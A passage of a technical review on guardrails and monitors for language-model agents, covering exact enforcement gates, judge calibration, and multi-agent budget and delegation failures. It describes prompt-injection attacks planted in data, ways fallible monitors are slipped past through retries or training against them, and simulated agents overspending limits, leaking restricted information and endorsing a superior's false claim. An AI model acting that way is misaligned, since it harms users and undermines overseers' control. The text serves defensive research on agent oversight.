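Pandya and colleagues also had the guardrail supervise other models, and compared it with a classifier trained to spot actions that would cause an immediate crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it rejected an action. The classifier didn't increase the number of cars that arrived. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped because the classifier flagged danger too late for the car to turn, so a monitor has to account for what its fallback can do.

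The shopping test used eight carts, a budget of \$50 and a limit of five removals. The guardrail and GPT-4o each kept seven of the eight orders within budget, while three small untrained models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods reliably. A short program that removed the five most expensive items would have done at least as well as any of them, so the test mainly shows that a model can learn such a rule from the text of a web page.

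In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model. The researchers told the guardrail which way to steer, so it only had to persuade the driver to follow its advice. It stepped in at 62.1% of time steps, and safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver instructed to follow only urgent advice, it stepped in at 72.4% of steps, and safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. It had learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capital letters.

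The simulated driver never changed, but a person who heard urgent warnings at most steps would probably start to ignore them, which would be an endogenous distribution shift.

Later predictive guardrails run much faster. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a running summary of the agent's actions and predicts the next state. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On a benchmark where risk builds up slowly, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs. But it can only pause or block an action, and has no recovery policy.

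Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, so the calibration limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Even that limit didn't carry over to AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers try to hijack an agent doing office work, banking and similar tasks. The false-alarm rate was 29.4% there, compared with 3.7% on the benchmark used for calibration.

### Rules a gate can enforce exactly

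A rule that can be checked without judging meaning can have a much stronger guarantee. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block each action before it takes effect. A gate enforces a rule exactly if it blocks every violation and never interferes with an agent that would have complied.

Take a rule that an agent may transfer at most $c$ dollars a day to any one recipient. The gate keeps a running total $s_{k,w}$ for each recipient $k$ and day $w$, and allows a transfer of $v$ dollars only if

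$$s_{k,w} + v \le c.$$

If the cap is \$100 and the agent has already sent \$60, the gate blocks a transfer of \$70 and allows one of \$40. The total starts at zero and the gate allows no transfer that would take it above the cap, so, as with a robot's filter, the guarantee holds whatever the agent learns.

This gate also never faces infeasibility, because blocking a transfer never adds to the total.

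Exact enforcement works only for safety properties. A rule that somebody must eventually confirm each payment is a liveness property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and none comes, the agent has broken the rule and nobody can take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to comply. Engineers can often rewrite such a rule as one about the past, for example by requiring confirmation before payment.

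Ray proves that a gate can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether the actions so far comply with it. The gate also needs correct facts, such as today's date from a clock that the agent can't alter.

Other agents can't break the spending cap because it restricts only the agent's own transfers. But a rule that the user's balance must never fall below \$500 can fail even if a gate blocks everything the agent proposes, because the landlord can collect the rent at any moment. A worst-case filter would need a limit on other people's withdrawals. If they could take at most \$800 before the next deposit, the agent would have to leave at least \$1,300 in the account.

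Mistakes in the rules are also a risk, as they were for hand-written shields. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can always tell if the counters only go up, as they do for spending caps and similar limits.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts exact enforcement into practice with 45 rules for simulated customer-service agents in retail, air travel and telecoms. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and they can refer to earlier events. For instance, an agent may exchange an item only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange, and the confirmation must come from a trusted record, not the agent's own account. If any information is missing, the system blocks the call.

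They proved that the program permits a call only when the written rules do. This guarantee depends on the program's records matching reality and on every consequential call passing through it. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call hadn't gone through, and to 70.9% when it was also told which rule it had broken.

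The formal rules cover only part of the companies' written policies. A language model that checked the conversations against the full policies found violations in 9.7% without the guardrail and 5.6% with it. That model can make mistakes too, but even exact enforcement of a rule can't enforce policy requirements that the rule omits.

Strict permissions can also make an agent much less useful. In a separate security test, limiting the agent to reading data reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required the agent to change something.

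### Rules that depend on meaning

An agent might have a rule never to email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a message contains personal information is harder. Engineers usually have a language model score the message, and the gate blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless messages. Ray applies a classic result in statistics to show that the information available to the model determines the best possible trade-off, so combining scores more cleverly can't improve on it without new information.

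Small error rates also add up. If the judge misses 1% of violations, its errors are independent, and the agent proposes 20 violations, the chance that the judge misses at least one is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold, as it set the margin around pedestrians. A 5% failure rate again requires at least 19 examples, but here they must be examples of violations, which are scarce. Ray tested 23 judges on 35 violations, using half for calibration each time. Half is fewer than 19, so every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

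A guard can be useless even if its overall accuracy looks good. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on individual tool calls. On one set, a guard designed to moderate text classified about 71% of the calls correctly because most of them were safe, but it scored zero on detecting unsafe calls.

Calibration on ordinary cases does not ensure safety against an adaptive adversary.

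### Why blocking changes the next proposal

Guards are often tested on recorded actions, but a real agent reacts when a guard blocks it, perhaps by giving up or trying something else. Recordings made without the guard don't contain that reaction.

Ray proves that recordings made without a gate can't predict how the gate will perform. For example, suppose two agents each take two steps. Half of each agent's first proposals are violations, and the judge can't tell which. Both agents always propose something harmless after an allowed first proposal, so their recordings without the gate look identical. After a block, agent A still proposes something harmless, but half of agent B's next proposals are violations.

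To rule out any violation, the gate must block each agent's first proposal. It can then let A continue, but it must also block B's second proposal. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per run for A and 1 for B. No amount of data recorded without the gate would reveal this difference.

A gate can block fewer harmless actions at the same risk limit if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's examples, a proposal is a violation 60% of the time when it follows a blocked high-risk action and only 2% of the time when it follows a blocked low-risk one, but the judge gives both proposals the same score. With the risk limited to 5% per run, a gate with memory blocks 0.55 harmless actions on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

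Ray then ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate. The agent was a small open model, and each setting covered 949 episodes. The strict gate used a smaller judge than the lenient one and a lower threshold:

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. This drawback was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. There the strict gate blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate did little harm, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

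A second run compared outcomes with and without each gate in each of the 389 episodes from the three areas where attacks had worked. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next.

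Some of these changes may be random variation, because the software didn't behave identically each time. Two runs of the same 389 episodes without a gate produced 45 and 38 successful attacks, so at least seven outcomes changed with no gate involved. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many such changes to expect. The drop from 45 successful attacks to 4 is far too large to be random variation.

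Other tests of how agents react are more reassuring. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports 31 cases in which an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, and the agent never switched to a different unsafe call. With so few cases, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about 9%. In the customer-service test, Sankar and colleagues found that explaining the broken rule increased the number of blocked actions agents corrected, from 34 to 48. Compared with a bare refusal, task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%.

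A guardrail could also suggest the correction. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks for 70 more, Sankar and colleagues' software can propose 40 and prove that the rules allow it, provided the user would accept a smaller amount. In a test on recorded refusals, the software found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of their details. The running system doesn't yet use this search.

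Each retry is another chance for a fallible guard to make a mistake. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), which checks agents that operate a computer, explains each refusal and allows at most two retries. Suppose a guard misses 10% of unsafe proposals and the agent makes three in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Limiting retries limits this risk, but an agent with a harmless goal may also run out of attempts.

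In a running agent, guards can do better than Ray's strict gate. Zheng and colleagues trained a guard on pairs of safe and unsafe actions taken in the same situation, giving more weight to whichever kind the guard was classifying less accurately. Across two test suites, it cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3%, while task success fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Lin and colleagues tested their guardrail with a running agent and found a safety rate of 72.92%, with 90.38% of task performance preserved.

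In all these tests, the agent's underlying model stayed the same. Training a robot with its worst-case filter in place made it better at its task. But if an agent is trained behind a fallible judge, and unsafe actions earn a reward whenever the judge misses them, training will favour the unsafe actions that the judge tends to miss. The spending cap would still hold, but the judge's measured error rate would no longer apply, even if nobody had changed the judge and no other agent had adapted.

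## What happens when several guarded language-model agents interact?

A guardrail can hold one agent to a spending cap. But if each guardrail checks only its own agent, the agents can together exceed the company's budget even though every purchase passes its check. Similarly, permissions and approvals can get lost as work moves from one agent to the next.

### Two purchases and one budget

Suppose a company allows \$100 a week for office supplies and has two purchasing agents, A and B. Each has a gate that caps its own spending at \$80. A buys a chair for \$60 and B buys toner for \$70. Both gates work correctly, but the company has spent \$130. The gates guarantee only that the agents' combined spending is at most \$160.

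Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget, and describes two remedies. The first is a shared ledger that allows a purchase of $v$ dollars only if

$$s_A + s_B + v \le 100.$$

Once A has bought the chair, the ledger blocks the toner because only \$40 is left.

The ledger has to check the total and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise, both gates could read a total of zero before the ledger records either purchase, and allow both purchases. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore reserves the most an action could cost before it starts, then corrects the figure. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It also reports that a program with a race between delegated agents exceeded its cap in all 30 runs.

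The second remedy is to give the agents quotas that add up to the budget, such as \$60 for A and \$40 for B. The agents then don't need to communicate, but B can't buy the toner even in a week when A buys nothing. The choice resembles the one between a central shield and separate lists of permitted actions.

Quotas give a cooperative guarantee, meaning that the budget holds only if every agent that can spend keeps to a quota. If a third agent gets the company's card details and has no quota, the total can exceed \$100 even if A and B keep to theirs. If the card issuer refuses any payment that would take the week's total above \$100, the budget holds whatever the agents do.

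Agents can also pass part of their budget to helpers. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires every agent $i$ to satisfy

$$c_i + \sum_{j \in \text{helpers}(i)} B_j \le B_i,$$

where $c_i$ is what the agent spends itself and $B_i$ is its budget. By induction down the chain of helpers, total spending never exceeds the first agent's budget, however often the agents retry. The software has to get the arithmetic right, though. An early version of *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative amounts, so an agent with \$40 could hand a helper minus \$20 and end up with \$60.

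### Showing agents the total is not enough

Heng tested both remedies on a team of three language-model agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. One planned, one ran commands and one checked the result. There were five runs of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Agents told the limit | 5 of 5 |
| Agents also shown the current total | 4 of 5 |
| Ledger refuses further commands | 0 of 5 |
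| Quotas of 14 and 6 commands | 0 of 5 |

Showing the agents the total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, which was still too many. The ledger stopped every run at exactly 20 commands. An earlier guard had made no difference because it counted entries in an internal record instead of commands.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found similar overspending in simulated customer service. A customer, played by a language model, contacted five agents in turn and sought money from each without mentioning earlier credits. Each agent could give a credit of up to \$20 without approval. A staff handbook limited the total to \$40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced this. Across ten models, the agents exceeded the \$40 limit in 47 of 60 runs, although each credit was within the \$20 limit.

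In one run, three credits had already used up the \$40 limit. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another \$10, and then the next agent looked up the new total and paid \$15. In about two thirds of the runs that broke the limit, the agent whose payment crossed it could see the earlier total. But agents had searched the policy in only an eighth of these runs, so many of them may have known the total without knowing the limit.

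Each agent could pay the customer only once, so the tools limited total credits that needed no approval to \$100. Lowering each agent's limit to \$8 would have guaranteed that the total stayed within \$40 without any communication, but would also have meant refusing some reasonable requests.

### Guarding agents from inside and outside

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail system for whole teams of agents. It checks user inputs, tool registrations, tool calls and their results, agents' replies, and the messages and handoffs between agents.

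How much a safety filter can check depends on the agent. An agent is instrumentable if its software lets engineers inspect and stop its actions before they take effect, which doesn't require access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. An opaque agent, such as another company's service, exposes only the messages it exchanges with others.

A database agent might retrieve statistics for a notification agent to email to a customer. An attacker could plant in the database an instruction to send private records to an outsider. If the defender can instrument the database agent, a local check can catch the instruction before the agent reads it. If the agent is opaque, the defender can first catch the attack in the agent's message to the notification agent.

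MAS-Guard has a local layer for agents that can be instrumented and a system layer for traffic between agents. The local layer uses a language model to look for planted instructions and for actions the user didn't ask for. The system layer checks messages against a written description of each agent's role. Ordinary code checks who may contact whom and in what format, while a language model evaluates the content. A check can allow an event, give the agent feedback, prompt the user to confirm, or block the event. If checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies.

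Kachuee and colleagues tested the system with three agent models on six sets of attacks. Attack success fell from between 27.1% and 30.9% to between 4.2% and 8.8%, and performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range they had set in advance. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, they also switched the layers off separately. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, leaving out one set that almost never worked on this model:

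| Set of attacks | No guard | Local layer only | System layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (several agents) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak (several agents) | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS (several agents) | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench (one agent) | 44.6% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| OverThink (one agent) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

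The system layer alone did as well as both layers together against attacks on teams, but it barely helped against attacks inside a single agent. Using only the system layer is the closest the tests come to opaque agents, and the results suggest that engineers can guard the traffic around an opaque agent fairly well but can't prevent an attacker from taking over the agent itself. Kachuee and colleagues also point out that checks at the boundary can't undo what an opaque agent has already done.

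Almost all of the system layer's benefit came from the language model's judgements. With only the fixed checks on routes, formats and capabilities, attack success across all six sets was 26.4%, compared with 27.1% without a guard. The attacks came from existing test suites, so the results are weak evidence of how MAS-Guard would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts. None of MAS-Guard's standard rules keeps a running total across agents, so the chair and the toner would both pass unless engineers added a ledger.

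*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It assigns a monitor to each of 20 risks, of which 8 concern single agents, 6 concern communication and 6 concern the whole system. The monitors only raise alerts, so a person or another system has to stop the agents.

When other agents are opaque, no guard can guarantee a valid action in every case. Heng proves that a decision-maker can guarantee one only if some action is valid in every situation that fits what it has observed. Suppose a supplier's agent replies that an order has failed, and would send the same reply whether or not it had charged the buyer's card. The buyer should order again if the card wasn't charged, but would pay twice by doing so if it was. Reading the reply more cleverly can't show which happened, but checking the card statement may be a valid action in both cases.

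Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which a hidden event had one of three possible results. A language model chose correctly in 12 to 17 of them, about what guessing would achieve. Longer reasoning, a second agent as reviewer and a majority vote didn't help significantly. When Heng added one sentence stating the missing fact, the model solved all 40.

### Handoffs, approvals and delegation

Ma and colleagues also built four simulated workplaces to test how rules get lost between agents. They ran each with ten models, then had other language models diagnose the failures and repair the software. They retested each repair in 20 new runs with a single model:

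| Step | Failure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Email to a customer misstates whether a discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Approval | Reviewer officially endorses a senior manager's false claim | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Delegation | Private information reaches an employee who isn't allowed to see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Routing | Contract review goes to an agent without access to the company's policies | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

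In the handoff test, a finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support a discount, but the committee that had to approve it hadn't received a request. The first agent's summary left out the manager's uncertainty in 94% of cases. The customer database had only four status labels, none of which fitted. When two records disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the version closer to an approval in 41 of 50 cases, and never flagged the contradiction. Later agents caught such errors in 60 of the 96 affected runs before the email went out.

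A guardrail that checked only the final email would find nothing wrong with its wording. It would need the committee's own record to detect that the approval didn't exist.

In the approval test, a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings blamed an outside supplier for an outage that the company had caused. Reviewers named the wrong cause in 45 of 120 runs, including 24 in which they blamed the supplier. When an intern made the same claim, they blamed the supplier in 2 of 120 runs. Reviewers who heard the claim from the vice-president opened fewer records and closed the case sooner, so a company that measured only speed would have rated them best. The repaired software required independent evidence before a cause could enter the official report.

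The delegation test used an assistant that couldn't read personnel files but could send requests to a specialist agent that could. The specialist had a way to check what the requesting employee was allowed to see but never used it for that purpose in 90 runs. The assistant passed on 70 of the 73 answers that contained restricted information. The fix attached the employee's permissions to the request, so the specialist's wider access no longer determined what it returned.

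These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in real companies. Ma and colleagues deliberately left protections out of the delegation test, for example. Each repair has also had only 20 test runs. Their audit of the repaired customer-service runs found no overspending, but it found other possible problems in 9 of the 20.

### Which robot assumptions still hold

A cooperative guarantee requires all agents to follow the same rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: a single organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Only the first setting lets one organisation put the same gate on every agent. With common rules, each organisation relies on the others to enforce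 them, and on the open internet an organisation can't assume that anyone enforces them.

Even a single organisation needs the gate, because agents don't reliably follow a rule just because it is written down, as Heng's test showed.

A worst-case guarantee requires limits on what the other agents can do. Tools can limit payments and file access, but language is much harder to limit. In the delegation test, a search for exact secret markers found only 32 of the 70 disclosures, because agents often paraphrased the information. Preventing the specialist from reading a file is safer than checking every sentence it writes about the file. The company may not know what tools an opaque agent has, but it can still limit what its own agents pay or send in response.

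Other agents can also change the facts between a check and an action. In Heng's simulation of a phone company's support desk, a figure changed after the agent had read it. A guard that checked only the company's current rules let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs. A guard that also checked whether the figure was still current prevented this every time.

A statistical guarantee holds only if agents behave as they did during calibration, but agents can change their behaviour within one conversation. When Ma and colleagues let agents revise their bids for a contract review after a first round, one agent described its abilities more confidently in 12 of 30 runs and less confidently in 7. Routing errors didn't clearly rise or fall, so the experiment shows adaptation but doesn't show that it caused harm.

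A customer can also adapt by taking a refused request to another agent. Like a retry, this gives the request another chance to get past a guard. A shared record of refusals would let the second guard take the first one's decision into account.

Model updates can change behaviour between conversations, sometimes for the worse. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke the \$40 limit in 6 of 6 runs and its successor, GPT-5.6 Terra, did so in 2 of 6, but disclosures of private information rose from 3 of 9 runs to 6 of 9. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, routing errors rose from 9 of 24 runs to 19 of 24, while broken spending limits fell from 5 of 6 to 3 of 6. Most of these samples are tiny, and every workplace agent in a run used the same model. In practice, a supplier might update just one agent in a chain, perhaps without anyone else noticing. A ledger would still work after such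 an update, but engineers would need to remeasure a language-model judge's error rate.

Changes in the company's rules can also make a guard outdated. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which new approval requirements took effect partway through. The simulation used no language models. A guard that kept its old rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. A guard that had the new rules but lacked the information to apply them blocked 2,618 valid actions.

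### Guardrails that block each other

Guardrails may also stop agents from completing harmless work. Suppose a buyer's guardrail forbids paying before the goods have shipped, and a seller's guardrail forbids shipping before payment. The agents cannot complete the sale while both obey their rules, a deadlock like that of two robots blocking each other's path. If the agents keep rewording their requests, the situation is closer to a livelock, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) defines as agents staying active without making effective progress.

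No one appears to have published a test in which two language-model guardrails block each other like this, so the likeness to deadlock is a hypothesis. The closest experiment is in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026). Its sales agents had to get a meeting from a scripted gatekeeper that demanded they follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their own rules forbade. They got the meeting in none of five runs without a recovery procedure, and in all five when the software cleared their conversation history and sent a prepared message.

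This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nakatsu and Wang wrote the recovery message to satisfy the gatekeeper's acceptance rules, which they knew. The runs without recovery also ended as soon as the software detected the deadlock, so those agents had no further chance to escape. When a language model wrote the message instead, all five attempts failed a fixed check for the required content, although a language-model monitor had approved four of them.

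Other work shows that agents can get stuck for related reasons. In *DPBench* (2026), language-model agents that needed the same resources at the same time deadlocked in up to 90% of cases. Three rounds of discussion beforehand reduced this to zero, as did instructions to pick up the resources in a fixed order. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible endless loops. One program kept prompting a model for a plan until it got one in the right format, with no limit on the number of attempts. A guardrail that rejects every plan could keep such a loop running, but the scan didn't test for this.

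Two guardrails on the same agent can also conflict. If one requires every refund message to include the customer's full name and another blocks all personal information, no refund message can pass both. MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict, which determines what happens to each message but can't produce one that both guardrails accept.

A limit on retries would stop an endless exchange but would not complete the sale. The buyer and seller could complete it by using an escrow service, which holds the payment until the goods arrive. The seller's guardrail would have to count money in escrow as payment, and the buyer's would have to allow the deposit before the goods ship. If different companies wrote the two guardrails, the companies would have to agree on these rules before their agents traded.
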